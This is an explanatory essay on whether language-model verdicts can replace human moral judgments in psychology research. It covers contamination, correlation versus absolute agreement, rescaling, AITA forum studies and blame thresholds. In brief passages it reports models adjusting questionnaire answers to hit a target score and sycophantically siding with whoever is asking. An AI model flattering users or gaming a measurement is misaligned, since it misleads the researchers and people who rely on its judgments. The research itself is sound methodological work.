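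*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires and found evidence of leakage. The models could accurately recall items, apply psychologists' scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a target score. A model that gives a typical human answer to such a questionnaire may be repeating training text about it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers not to reuse well-known items word for word, and to try parallel versions.

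Researchers can also use material written after the model's training ended, or a model with public training data. Hullman and colleagues describe another option for those who care only about a fixed collection. Someone with 100,000 forum posts can get human verdicts on a random sample and use them to estimate the model's accuracy on the whole collection. This works even if the model has memorised some of the posts, because the sample contains them in the same proportion, apart from chance variation. The estimate applies only to that collection, so researchers can't assume it holds for next year's posts.

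### Does a thermometer need to feel the heat?

Many of these objections concern how a model arrives at a verdict, and a defender can answer that this doesn't matter, since a thermometer can measure a fever without having one. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, connects this attitude to reliabilism, the view that a good record of results can justify trust in a process nobody understands. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) takes a similar approach, treating the model as a fixed prediction rule and examining how much human data an ordinary learning algorithm would need to predict equally well.

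The reply is stronger for verdicts than for many other measurements, because the target is human opinion, including its mistakes. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored how attracted the couples were. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both had taken negative phrasing as a sign of rejection. This shared mistake is a failure if the aim is to measure attraction, but a model used to estimate how attracted people *think* the couples are should reproduce it.

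The comparison with a thermometer fails because a model is less predictable in new conditions. Physics explains why mercury expands with heat, and also why a mercury thermometer stops working at −39 °C, where mercury freezes. Nobody has a comparable theory of when a model's verdicts stop matching people's, so users know whether they match only in conditions where someone has checked.

In *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, Pita (2026) argues that it matters why a model is right, even if it is reliably right, because agreement alone can't show a researcher where it goes wrong. He tested AMALIA, Portugal's publicly funded language model, on whether texts express a moral concern with authority. The model first answered that question directly. It then answered narrower questions, such as whether the text mentions an authority and whether it passes judgment on how someone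 uses power, and a fixed rule from moral theory combined the answers. AMALIA's agreement with trained human coders was within six points of that of much larger models, but the theory's rule could account for only about half of its performance.

Pita takes the shortfall as a sign of shortcuts. It could also mean that the small model is bad at the narrower questions, since a larger model showed no such gap on the same texts. Even if Pita is right, a researcher who only needs to count the texts that mention authority in this sense could accept shortcuts, as long as the errors are unrelated to what the study compares.

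That proviso is where the reply most often fails. Let Z be 1 when a narrator is a woman and 0 when he is a man, and let ε be the model's verdict minus the human one, with "at fault" as 1. Hullman and colleagues show that in a simple regression the error in the estimated effect of Z is

Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

which here equals the average error for women minus the average error for men. Suppose people blame 30% of narrators of either gender, while the model blames 26% of the women and 34% of the men. If there are equally many of each, the model's overall rate is exactly right, and it could agree with people on 90% of the disputes. It would still produce a gender gap of 8 percentage points that doesn't exist among people.

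Pita describes a study in which Ashwin and colleagues had four models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using nineteen categories that sociologists had developed. In ten categories, the models' errors varied with who was speaking. For low educational ambition, the errors differed enough between parents of sons and parents of daughters to reverse the sign of the relationship between a child's sex and low ambition. A conventional classifier trained on the sociologists' own codes made errors that varied with the speaker in only one category, so the task wasn't impossible.

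A researcher can detect such errors by comparing model and human verdicts within each group, if the sample is large enough. Desai and colleagues found no reported validation for 8 of the 50 measurement tasks they examined, and some of the other checks were tiny, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. In the invented example, with 25 narrators of each gender, the difference between the two average errors would have a standard error of about 9 points, so the false 8-point gap could easily go unnoticed.

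## Whether matching averages show matching judgment

Most of the correlations used to argue for substitution, including GPT-3.5's 0.95 in 2023, compare a model's ratings with the average human rating of each case. A model can reach a correlation that high while disagreeing with people about almost every case, which limits how far defenders can use it as evidence that the model judges roughly as people do.

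### Sixty situations

Matthew Grizzard of Ohio State University and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, which the university summarises in *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). They had 940 people rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, then compared the average ratings with predictions from two OpenAI models, the older text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o. Wu and Dreher describe the correlation between the models' ratings and the human averages as almost perfect, yet the ratings differed clearly from the averages on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral actions as better.

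The models also used few distinct scores. Across the 60 situations, one model gave nine different scores and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Each model therefore gave the same score to some situations that people rated quite differently.

Averaging explains part of this contrast. A person answering in whole numbers can give only a few scores, but the average of many people's answers can fall on almost any decimal. Comparing the model with a single careful person would be fairer. Still, a researcher who replaces the human average with the model's score needs those decimals, because many experimental effects are smaller than one point on the scale.

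### What a correlation leaves out

The correlation between human ratings h and model ratings m is

r = Cov(h, m) / (s_h × s_m)

where the covariance, Cov(h, m), measures how far the two sets of ratings move together around their own averages, and s_h and s_m are their standard deviations. Suppose the model's ratings follow the human ones exactly along a straight line, m = a + b × h, with b above zero. Then the covariance is b × s_h² and s_m is b × s_h, so r is 1. The constant a drops out because the formula only uses distances from the average, and b cancels. A model could be two points too harsh on everything, or exaggerate every difference threefold, and still have a perfect correlation with people.

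The invented ratings below run from −4 (very wrong) to 4 (very right). Model A rates every act one point lower than people do. Model B's ratings are 1.5 times the human ratings. Model C uses only three scores.

| Act | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a partner's messages | −2.4 | −3.4 | −3.6 | −2 |
| Skips a friend's wedding for a concert | −1.6 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2 |
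| Refuses to lend a brother money | −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Tells a friend her boyfriend is cheating | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Drives a neighbour to hospital at night | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 2 |
| Average rating | −0.2 | −1.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Acts rated below zero | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Correlation with people | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A researcher relying on Model A's ratings would misjudge how wrong people think an act is and how many of these acts they condemn. Comparisons between acts would still be right, since Model A and people both rate reading the messages 0.8 points worse than skipping the wedding.

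Model B ranks the acts correctly and also gets right which ones are wrong, because a rating of zero stays at zero. But it stretches every difference by half, so the gap of 0.8 points between the first two acts becomes 1.2. Such stretching may be one reason models overstated effect sizes when researchers had them repeat published experiments. It also invalidates any study of whether an effect is big enough to matter.

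With Model C, the difference between the messages and the wedding disappears, so an experimenter would conclude that people see none. The two models in Grizzard's study combined these faults. They rated bad acts worse and good acts better than people did, which stretches the scale. They also rated neutral acts better, which suggests some upward shift, and their few distinct scores resemble Model C's.

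Other statistics do detect a shift. *ADAPTS* (2026), which evaluates a system for rating the severity of patients' symptoms, supplements correlation with two forms of the intraclass correlation coefficient. This coefficient compares the variation between cases with the total variation, including variation from the raters. A constant difference between raters lowers the form that measures absolute agreement but doesn't affect the form that measures consistency. For Model A, consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 0.89. Absolute agreement is still high, even though the model is a full point too harsh, because the five acts differ from one another by much more than a point. Researchers who care about the level of the ratings therefore also need the average error in scale points.

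Many evaluations still rely on correlation. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported correlations between model and expert scores, with a median of 0.69. It advises reading these correlations separately from measures of agreement.

### Newer models and the size of the gap

Text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o are old, and the best reply to Grizzard's study uses newer models. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of 144 moral scenarios from 727 Americans who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Half the scenarios came from the 2023 study of GPT-3.5, and the other half were new versions with changed meanings. Correlations with the human averages for the four models tested ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5.

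The researchers also reported the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between model and people. Its square root gives the size of a typical miss in scale points. On the scale from −4 to 4, that was 1.4 points for GPT-3.5, 1.2 for GPT-4o-mini, 1.0 for GPT-5 and 0.75 for Qwen-3-32B. Someone choosing a model by correlation alone would have picked GPT-5, even though its typical miss was a third larger than Qwen's.

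Dillion and colleagues defend the models by noting that the three newer ones showed no significant tendency to rate the scenarios higher or lower than people did on average. This is good evidence against a large constant shift like Model A's, but it can't rule out a stretch, where ratings are too extreme at both ends of the scale. Model B's ratings are off by nearly 0.8 points per act, but its average is within 0.1 points of the human average because its errors on bad acts cancel its errors on good ones.

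They also argue that a statistically significant gap may be too small to matter. They split their human sample into random halves 1,000 times and compared the two halves' averages for each scenario. The halves differed by 0.23 points on average, and this gap was significantly above zero every time. That is hardly surprising, since an absolute gap can't be negative and chance alone makes it positive. It does mean that a count such as 52 out of 60 isn't enough to judge a model by, without the size of the gaps. But in Dillion and colleagues' own data, Qwen's typical miss of 0.75 points was about three times the gap between two halves of the public. (The comparison is rough, because squaring gives large misses more weight.)

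### What rescaling can repair

A researcher with human ratings for some of the cases can fit a straight line that predicts the human rating from the model's, then use it to adjust the model's ratings for the rest. The line adds one point to Model A's ratings and divides Model B's by 1.5, after which both match the human ratings exactly. This method can't fully correct Model C, because it rates the first two acts −2, and any formula would give both the same new rating.

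Rescaling can remove some of the differences between real models. For *StereoTales* (2026), Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues had 23 models write stories and used statistical tests to find which traits the models tended to put together, such as being a woman and having an administrative job. They asked 247 people in the United Kingdom and the same models to rate 1,580 of these associations on a five-point scale for whether they reinforce a harmful stereotype. Ratings from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-4o correlated almost equally with the human averages, at 0.59 and 0.58. But for an association that people rated 2, the fitted lines give a rating of about 1.3 for Gemini and about 2.6 for GPT-4o. When the researchers subtracted each model's own average from its ratings, most of the differences between model families disappeared.

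The remaining differences followed a pattern that nearly all the families shared. Compared with people, the models underrated the harm of stereotypes about age, education, income, religion and several other attributes by 0.13 to 0.31 points, and overrated it for gender by 0.12. Suppose people find a stereotype about gender and one about income equally harmful. The models would typically rate the one about gender higher. Rescaling can't correct this because the formula uses only the model's rating, so it can't raise the ratings for one topic and lower them for the other. A separate correction for each topic would work, but the researcher would first have to suspect that the error depends on the topic and collect human ratings for each one.

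### The doctor who reports a fraud

The whistleblower study by Wu and Dreher has a larger gap of this second kind. The doctor, Dr Bauer, either keeps silent about the colleague's false billing or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities, or a national newspaper. Each respondent read one version and rated Dr Bauer's motives and character from 1 to 6. The motives were duty, helping others, self-interest and harming others.

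The human ratings came from two earlier samples. In one, 125 people read about the fraud as a recent event in their own team, and in the other, 742 people read a version in which they heard about it some time afterwards. Wu and Dreher gave five models both sets of materials, with 200 simulated respondents for each version of the story.

The models' character ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.90 to 0.95 in the smaller sample and 0.75 to 0.94 in the larger. Each correlation is based on only four averages, one for each thing Dr Bauer might do, and Wu and Dreher caution against treating them as sufficient evidence. If two sets of four numbers are unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so about one pair in 20 will reach 0.90 or more. A high correlation is also easy to get with these human ratings, because a judge that rated silence low and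 all three kinds of report equally high would already correlate with the smaller sample's ratings at 0.84.

Llama-3.1-8B's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with people's, yet it rated the character of a silent Dr Bauer and one who went to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08. People gave 2.70 and 3.38. Wu and Dreher had earlier tried another index of similarity, Tucker's congruence coefficient, which was even less informative. The models scored between 0.943 and 0.956 on it in the smaller sample, but a judge that answered 3.5 to every question would have scored 0.964.

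The models and people differed most clearly on motives. Only the models rated a doctor who reported the fraud as having a greater wish to help others than one who stayed silent. Noise in the small human sample can't explain this difference. People's ratings in that sample changed by −0.01 points (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 0.48), and even the smallest rise among the models was above that range. In the larger sample, people's ratings also barely changed, averaging 3.16 after silence and 3.08 after a report.

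The table applies the same kind of straight-line correction to GPT-4o's ratings of character and of the wish to help. The averages come from Wu and Dreher's smaller sample and the matching model run. Each rescaled column uses the line that best fits the four human averages.

| What Dr Bauer did | Character: people | Character: GPT-4o | Character: rescaled | Wish to help: people | Wish to help: GPT-4o | Wish to help: rescaled |
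|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept silent | 2.70 | 2.53 | 2.63 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 3.22 |
| Told the hospital | 4.34 | 4.96 | 4.04 | 3.38 | 4.88 | 3.24 |
| Told the authorities | 4.05 | 4.92 | 4.02 | 3.53 | 4.93 | 3.24 |
| Told a newspaper | 3.38 | 4.51 | 3.78 | 2.80 | 4.79 | 3.24 |

In its character ratings, GPT-4o exaggerated how much people prefer a doctor who reports. Shrinking those ratings cuts the average error from 0.70 points to 0.20.

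The rescaled ratings of the wish to help are also close to the human ones, but only because the formula gives the model's answers almost no weight. GPT-4o's ratings correlate with people's at just 0.04, so the best-fitting line is almost flat and predicts roughly the overall human average of 3.24 whatever Dr Bauer did. The model adds almost nothing to what the researcher already knew from people. The correction also misses the one noticeable difference in the human ratings, the drop when Dr Bauer goes to a newspaper. Correcting each version of the story separately would restore the drop, but that requires human ratings of every version, and a researcher who has those doesn't need the model. Statistical correction with a sample of human verdicts can remove such gaps in a large collection, but it also relies on people for the information the model lacks.

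### When only the verdict counts

A defender would be partly right to say that all this matters to psychologists who study motives but not to someone who only wants to know whether people approve of whistleblowers. All five models rated Dr Bauer's character higher on average after a report than after silence, as people did, so any of them would have been enough for a researcher who needed only the direction.

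The match in averages is less reassuring for reports to a newspaper. In the larger sample, people rated the character of a Dr Bauer who went to the newspaper only 0.19 points higher than that of one who kept silent, while the models put the difference at 0.52 to 2.25 points. People also rated the newspaper-reporting doctor's desire to harm others at an average of 3.74 out of 6, compared with 1.40 to 2.21 from the models. The models may have overrated the doctor's character because they took a kinder view of the motive, though the study can't establish that.

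Wu and Dreher did examine how ratings of the wish to harm relate to ratings of character. Among people, each extra point of perceived wish to harm went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, after controlling for the other motives and what Dr Bauer did. In most of the models, the difference ranged from 0.07 points lower to 0.01 points higher. Some of that weakness may arise because the models' ratings bunched near the end of the scale, which can distort such estimates. The analysis also wasn't preregistered, and it covers one scenario and five models that newer ones have since overtaken.

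If the weaker link is real, though, it would affect studies that measure only a verdict. Suppose an experimenter adds a sentence saying that Dr Bauer had long wanted to humiliate the colleague, and measures how much this lowers people's opinion of the doctor. A model whose verdicts depend little on hostility would understate the drop, even if its ratings of the original four versions matched the human averages exactly.

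## How far models agree with people about real disputes

The story about Dr Bauer fits in a paragraph, and its versions differ only in what the doctor did. A real quarrel is harder to judge. A typical AITA post is several hundred words long, is written by one of the parties, and mixes events with excuses and old grievances. A reader has to work out which details matter before deciding who is at fault.

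Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven models 10,826 of these posts from October 2022 to March 2023, a period they chose because, as far as they knew, the models' training data didn't cover it. They gave each model the forum's definitions of its five labels and asked it for one label and a paragraph of explanation. Each model judged every post three times, except GPT-4, which judged each post twice because of the cost. They used the forum's official verdict, taken from the top comment, as the human benchmark.

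In one post, the narrator's 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, asks the narrator to go into a shop and buy her Plan B, an emergency contraceptive that the shop keeps locked up. The narrator tells her to do it herself. The top commenter blamed the narrator, because teaching the sister confidence wasn't worth risking an unwanted pregnancy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also blamed the narrator, but for a lack of empathy with the sister's anxiety. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 cleared the narrator, GPT-4 and Mistral found nobody at fault, and Gemma blamed both siblings. Most of the models focused on anxiety and independence and gave no weight to the fact that the sister needed emergency contraception. The researchers picked this example partly because the verdicts varied so much, so it isn't typical.

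### Seven models and one forum

The table gives the share of posts in which each judge blamed only the narrator (YTA) or only the other party (NTA). The last column shows how consistent each model's verdicts were when it judged the same posts again.

| Judge | Only the narrator at fault | Only the other party at fault | Agreement with itself (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's official verdict | 17% | 76.4% | – |
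| GPT-4 | 12.7% | 75% | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku | 8.3% | 86.9% | 0.89 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 7.3% | 88.1% | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.3% | 55.3% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B | 14.7% | 60.8% | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.2% | 7.6% | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.2% | 1% | 0.37 |

Judging the same posts, the models blamed the narrator alone in 6% to 79% of them. The results also depend on how the labels are coded. Mistral looks the most lenient in the first column, but it found both sides at fault in another 35.5% of posts. Under the usual two-way coding, which counts those narrators as at fault, Mistral blamed 42% of narrators, the same as GPT-3.5 and about twice the forum's rate.

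GPT-4's verdicts had the highest agreement with the official ones, with an alpha of 0.34. Given how often each label occurred, that alpha corresponds to matching labels on roughly 74% of posts. Answering NTA every time would have matched the official verdict on 76% of posts, but with an alpha slightly below zero.

Little of GPT-4's disagreement with Reddit can be random, since its self-agreement was 0.85. Some may come from the benchmark, because the top comment doesn't always match the majority verdict. Nobody can say how high a human judge would score on this test, because each post has only one official verdict.

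Llama 2 and Mistral had negative alphas with every other model. Very different base rates can produce a negative alpha, so these values don't necessarily mean that the two models blamed the people whom others cleared. Suppose people blame 20% of narrators, a model blames 80%, and their verdicts are unrelated. They will agree on 32% of cases (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2). Alpha calculates chance agreement from both judges' pooled verdicts, which here are split evenly, so chance agreement is 50% and alpha is (0.32 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or −0.36. Kappa would be 0 because it uses each judge's own base rate.

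### What newer models change

All seven models are now obsolete. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from early 2025, mainly to test whether changes in wording or prompt would alter the verdicts of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. On the unaltered posts, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96% of cases, and DeepSeek V3 in 87%. Pairs of models agreed on 63% to 77% of posts, with an average of 71% and kappas between 0.32 and 0.62.

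These figures compare the models with one another, but they also set an upper limit on how often the models can agree with people. When two models give different verdicts on a post, at most one of them can match Reddit's. Since two models differed on 29% of posts on average, the four models' average agreement with any single set of human verdicts can't exceed about 85%, and it could be much lower.

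More recent models usually agree with people on shorter cases. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 500 items selected from ETHICS, an older collection of brief moral questions, with three people judging each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority on 88% to 89% of items. Two human annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

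The reported kappas make the models look better than that, at about 0.85 between the models and the human majority and 0.76 among the annotators. But the highest kappa, 0.857 at 88.9% agreement, implies chance agreement of only 22%. Each item offered two options, and two judges who use them at similar rates will agree by chance at least half the time. The 22% probably comes from pooling the differently named labels from five types of question. With chance agreement of 50%, kappa would be about 0.78, close to the annotators' 0.76.

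This is much better than GPT-4's result on AITA, but the tasks differ too much to credit the improvement to the models alone. Machidon and colleagues deliberately kept short, clear items. One is about whether a seller deserves good publicity from a customer who bought a nice truck. All three people thought this expectation was reasonable, but the three frontier models didn't. Results vary more on other material. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), agreement with a human vote on 100 dilemmas ranged from 62% to 88% depending on the model.

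### When people themselves are divided

Because the official verdict doesn't record how close a dispute was, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used the individual comments. They took AITA posts from the second half of 2024 and kept only comments with the two main labels, reading NTA as "acceptable" and YTA as "unacceptable". Their final set has 1,618 disputes with 51,776 human judgments, or 32 per dispute. They asked each model about a dispute as many times as there were human judgments and compared the shares:

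gap = | share of people answering "acceptable" − share of model answers "acceptable" |

If 60% of commenters found the narrator's conduct acceptable and 90% of a model's answers did, the gap is 0.30. The average gap across all disputes was about 0.25 for the GPT models, the group closest to the commenters, and 0.28 for the Claude models. A panel that drew each answer from a randomly chosen model had a slightly smaller gap, 0.22.

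*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), a preprint by Russo, Röttger and colleagues, found that models came close to the human split when at least 90% of people agreed. On the most contested disputes, where the majority was below 60%, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel. For an evenly divided dispute, a gap of 0.34 means the model gave the same answer about 84% of the time. According to the preprint, the models usually favored "acceptable" in these contested cases.

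Part of the gap depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same prompt again. Raising it from 0 to 1 reduced GPT-4o-mini's gap from 0.34 to 0.25 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.41 to 0.29. Researchers often choose a low temperature to make their results repeatable, but this also removes what little variety the model's verdicts have.

One weakness of the comparison is that commenters judged the original posts, while the models judged retellings by GPT-4o-mini. Russo and colleagues used the retellings to make the posts harder to recognise from training data. They then discarded every retelling that GPT-4o-mini still identified as resembling an AITA post, leaving 7.2% of them. In a check with 100 people, those who read the retellings gave the same answers about the main facts as those who read the originals 86% to 92% of the time.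 That check covered who was involved and what they had done, but a verdict may depend on a smaller detail, like the item on the sister's shopping list.

With the original posts, the models matched commenters well when more than 90% of commenters supported the narrator, but much less well when more than 90% were against. With the retellings, the models did about equally well in both cases. Russo and colleagues attribute the difference to sycophancy, a tendency to side with whoever is asking. Researchers who use unedited posts may therefore find a larger gap between models and people than Russo and colleagues did in disputes where people blame the narrator.

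### Matching the majority and matching the split

An average gap of 0.25 is hard to interpret without a comparison, so the table adds two invented judges. One always gives the majority's verdict, and the other ignores the dispute and answers "acceptable" exactly half the time. Russo and colleagues' disputes fall into five equally large bands, from those with a 50–60% majority to those with 90–100%, and each judge's gap is calculated from the midpoints of these bands.

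| Judge | Match with the majority verdict | Average gap | Gap on the most contested disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority's verdict | 100% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Answers "acceptable" half the time | 50% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| GPT models | – | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Panel of models | – | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The GPT models' average gap of 0.25 means that their answers were no closer to the human split, on average, than those of the invented judge that reads nothing and divides its answers evenly. We can't infer from this gap how often the models side with the majority, because the invented judge that is always right about the majority has the same average gap as the one that reads nothing.

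The equal bands overrepresent contested disputes. People agree about most AITA posts, so the average would probably be lower for an ordinary sample.

This distinction also resolves an apparent conflict with an earlier study. *SOCIALGAZE* (Vijjini, Menon and colleagues, 2024) reports that models come closer to the majority opinion as people disagree more, whereas Russo and colleagues found that the match gets worse. Both can be true of the same model. Suppose 95% of people clear the narrator in one group of disputes and 75% do in another, while a model clears the narrator in 90% of its answers to the first group and 95% to the second. The model sides with the majority more often on the divided disputes, but the gap between its rate of clearing the narrator and people's is 0.20 there, compared with 0.05 on the clear ones.

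The two studies also differ in what counts as disagreement. Vijjini and colleagues kept about 1,500 posts on which more than 70% of the verdicts agreed, and more than half of these posts were unanimous. Their most divided posts would therefore fall in the middle of Russo and colleagues' range.

Their own evidence for the claim is also mixed. Two of the smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B, did worse on posts with a 70–90% majority than on those with 90–99%. All the models, including GPT-3.5, had trouble even with unanimous posts.

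Their measure may explain some of this. Macro-F1 averages a model's scores on the two verdicts, so the rare verdict "at fault" counts as much as the common one. Each score rises as the model finds more of the relevant cases and falls as it raises more false alarms. Suppose a model correctly blames 80% of the narrators whom the majority blames and correctly clears 80% of the rest. Its macro-F1 is 0.76 if the majority blames 25% of narrators, but 0.58 if the majority blames only 5%, because most of the model's "at fault" verdicts are then false alarms. Unanimous posts may well include a smaller share of blamed narrators than divided ones, in which case a model would score lower on them even if it judged them just as well.

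GPT-3.5 often blamed narrators whom the majority had cleared. With a simple prompt, it found 51% of narrators at fault, while the majority blamed 16%. Its macro-F1 was 0.52, not far above the 0.46 that a judge would score by clearing everyone. When it first summarised the post and listed each side's actions, it blamed 24% of narrators and its macro-F1 rose to 0.63.

The kind of match a researcher needs depends on the outcome being measured. A model used to sort posts by the community's verdict only has to match the majority, but an experimenter usually needs it to match the split in opinion, because most manipulations change some people's minds but not everyone's. Suppose that mentioning an earlier favour raises the share of people who blame the narrator from 45% to 55%. A model that always gives the majority's verdict would go from 0% blame to 100%, so the experimenter would report an effect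 of 100 percentage points instead of 10. If the favour raised blame from 55% to 65%, the same model would show no effect.

### Whether a panel of models can stand in for a crowd

If one model gives nearly the same answer every time, combining several models with different leanings might recover some of the disagreement found among people. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study, three to five of the seven models usually agreed on a label. When more models chose YTA, a larger share of commenters had chosen it too, on average, and the same was true of NTA. The four larger models each showed a similar pattern across their own repeated answers, but Llama 2 and Gemma did not.

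So the number of models that vote for a label contains information about how divided people are, but it isn't an estimate of the share of people who would agree. Five votes out of seven don't mean 71% of people would. Llama 2 chose NTA for only 1% of posts, so the panel could almost never unanimously clear a narrator, however obvious the case. A researcher would need human verdicts on some of the posts to learn what share of people each vote count corresponds to.

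Russo and colleagues' panel of models had a gap of 0.22, only slightly smaller than the 0.23 of its best member, OpenAI's o1. With a panel, researchers don't need to know in advance which model will be best. But the panel's members disagree because companies built them differently, so their disagreements may not resemble those between people.

Giving the models human characteristics didn't help either. When Russo and colleagues told them to answer as Reddit users of the ages and genders that commenters had disclosed, the gap was 0.29. With profiles inferred from commenters' other Reddit activity, the gap was 0.27.

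A different kind of profile worked much better. Russo and colleagues measured how often commenters appealed to each of 60 values, such as honesty or privacy, in disputes on a given topic. Each time they asked the model about a dispute, they drew a new set of values at random from those frequencies and told it to judge by them. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and on the most contested disputes from 0.31 to 0.05. A judge that always divides its answers evenly does as well on the most contested disputes, but its average gap over all disputes is 0.25. The profiles must therefore have varied the model's answers where people were divided while keeping them close to people's answers in the clear cases.

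On 300 posts that hadn't contributed to the list of values, the gap fell from 0.24 to 0.11, so the method also works on new disputes from the same forum. It still needs thousands of human comments to supply the values, although the model never receives people's votes on the dispute it is judging.

### The reasons models give

The profiles may have helped because models' own explanations draw on a narrower range of values than people's. In Russo and colleagues' data, the ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2%. The two lists shared nine values, but models mentioned a few of these much more often, especially autonomy, which accounted for 22.3% of their mentions and 5.5% of people's.

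The contrast was milder within single disputes. On a scale where 0 means that all mentions are of one value and 1 means that all values are equally common, explanations of the same dispute averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. Some difference is to be expected because the human explanations came from dozens of people, while the models' came from repeated answers to a prompt that asked for a concise rationale.

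Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, offer evidence that models can identify more considerations than they mention. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write checklists of what a good analysis should cover for 100 dilemmas. Philosophers had already written checklists for the same dilemmas. The models' checklists captured 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' checklists, whereas the models' ordinary answers had scored only 68% to 72% against them. Llama 3.2 3B, a much weaker model, also captured 81%, which suggests that long checklists score well easily or that the automated judge scored too leniently. Even so, a researcher who wants a model's full range of reasons should ask for it directly, rather than assume that a short verdict includes every reason the model could identify.

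Machidon and colleagues compared reasons as well as verdicts. In one item, a driver is asked whether he is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and replies that he isn't, because he stole the car. All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether the driver owes the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. Across the items about duties and excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38% of the time) and the frontier models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%).

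People also disagreed with each other about reasons. When annotators judged an everyday act wrong, they could select several of ten principles, such as harm or promise-keeping, as reasons. The overlap between two sets of selections, meaning the principles they shared as a proportion of all those in either set, averaged 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two frontier models. A model's reasons therefore matched a person's only a little less closely than another person's did, but three frontier models gave much less varied reasons than three people.

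## How a model's readiness to blame changes the result

Two judges can agree completely on which narrators behaved worse and still blame very different numbers of them. Suppose one narrator forgot to return a borrowed book, another cancelled dinner an hour beforehand, a third read a colleague's private email, and a fourth sold a sister's bicycle without asking. Both judges rank the acts from mildest to worst in that order. But one judge blames only the narrator who sold the bicycle, which is 25% of the narrators, while the other blames everyone except the one who forgot the book, which is 75%.

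These judges differ in their blame threshold, which is how strong the case against someone must be before a judge returns "at fault". Measures of ranking depend only on the strength of the case, so they can't show a judge's threshold.

Real judges also misread some cases, so researchers measure their sensitivity (here, the share of at-fault people they blame) and specificity (the share of innocent people they clear), using human verdicts to determine who counts as at fault. A conservative judge returns "at fault" less often than people do, typically because it misses many faults and clears nearly all innocent people. A strict judge returns it more often, typically because it catches most faults but also blames many innocent people.

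### What the threshold does to a comparison

Suppose people blame 40% of narrators in disputes between flatmates (group A) and 20% of narrators in disputes about loans (group B). The rate of fault that a judge reports for a group is

reported rate = c × π + (1 − k) × (1 − π)

where π is the share of narrators people blame, c is the share of faults the judge catches, and k is the share of innocents it clears. A conservative judge that catches 50% of faults and clears 98% of innocents reports 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.60, or 21.2%, for group A. For group B it reports 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80, or 11.6%. The gap between the groups has shrunk from 20 points to 9.6.

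When c and k are the same in both groups, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by c + k − 1, which is 0.48 here. A strict judge therefore shrinks the gap too. The table also includes a strict judge that catches 95% of faults and clears 60% of innocent people, and a conservative judge that catches different shares of faults in the two groups.

| Judge | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
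| People | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| Conservative, catches 50% of faults in both groups | 21.2% | 11.6% | 9.6 |
| Strict, catches 95% of faults in both groups | 62% | 51% | 11 |
| Conservative, catches 35% in A and 80% in B | 15.2% | 17.6% | −2.4 |

The conservative judge in the second row distorts the ratio between the groups less than the strict judge does. People blame twice as many narrators in A as in B. The ratio is 1.8 with the conservative judge but only 1.2 with the strict one, because the strict judge's false alarms add a large amount to both rates. Collecting more disputes doesn't correct either problem and only makes the researcher more certain of the wrong gap.

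In the last row, the difference between the groups changes sign, so a researcher would conclude that people quarrelling about loans are slightly more often at fault than flatmates. If the judge clears 98% of innocent people, this happens whenever its catch rate in A is below roughly half its catch rate in B.

This can happen even if the judge isn't prejudiced against either group. Suppose most faults between flatmates are small, such as leaving dishes in the sink for a week, while most faults over loans are serious, such as refusing to repay a friend. A judge that applied the same high threshold for blame to everyone would then miss many of the flatmates' faults but few of those over loans.

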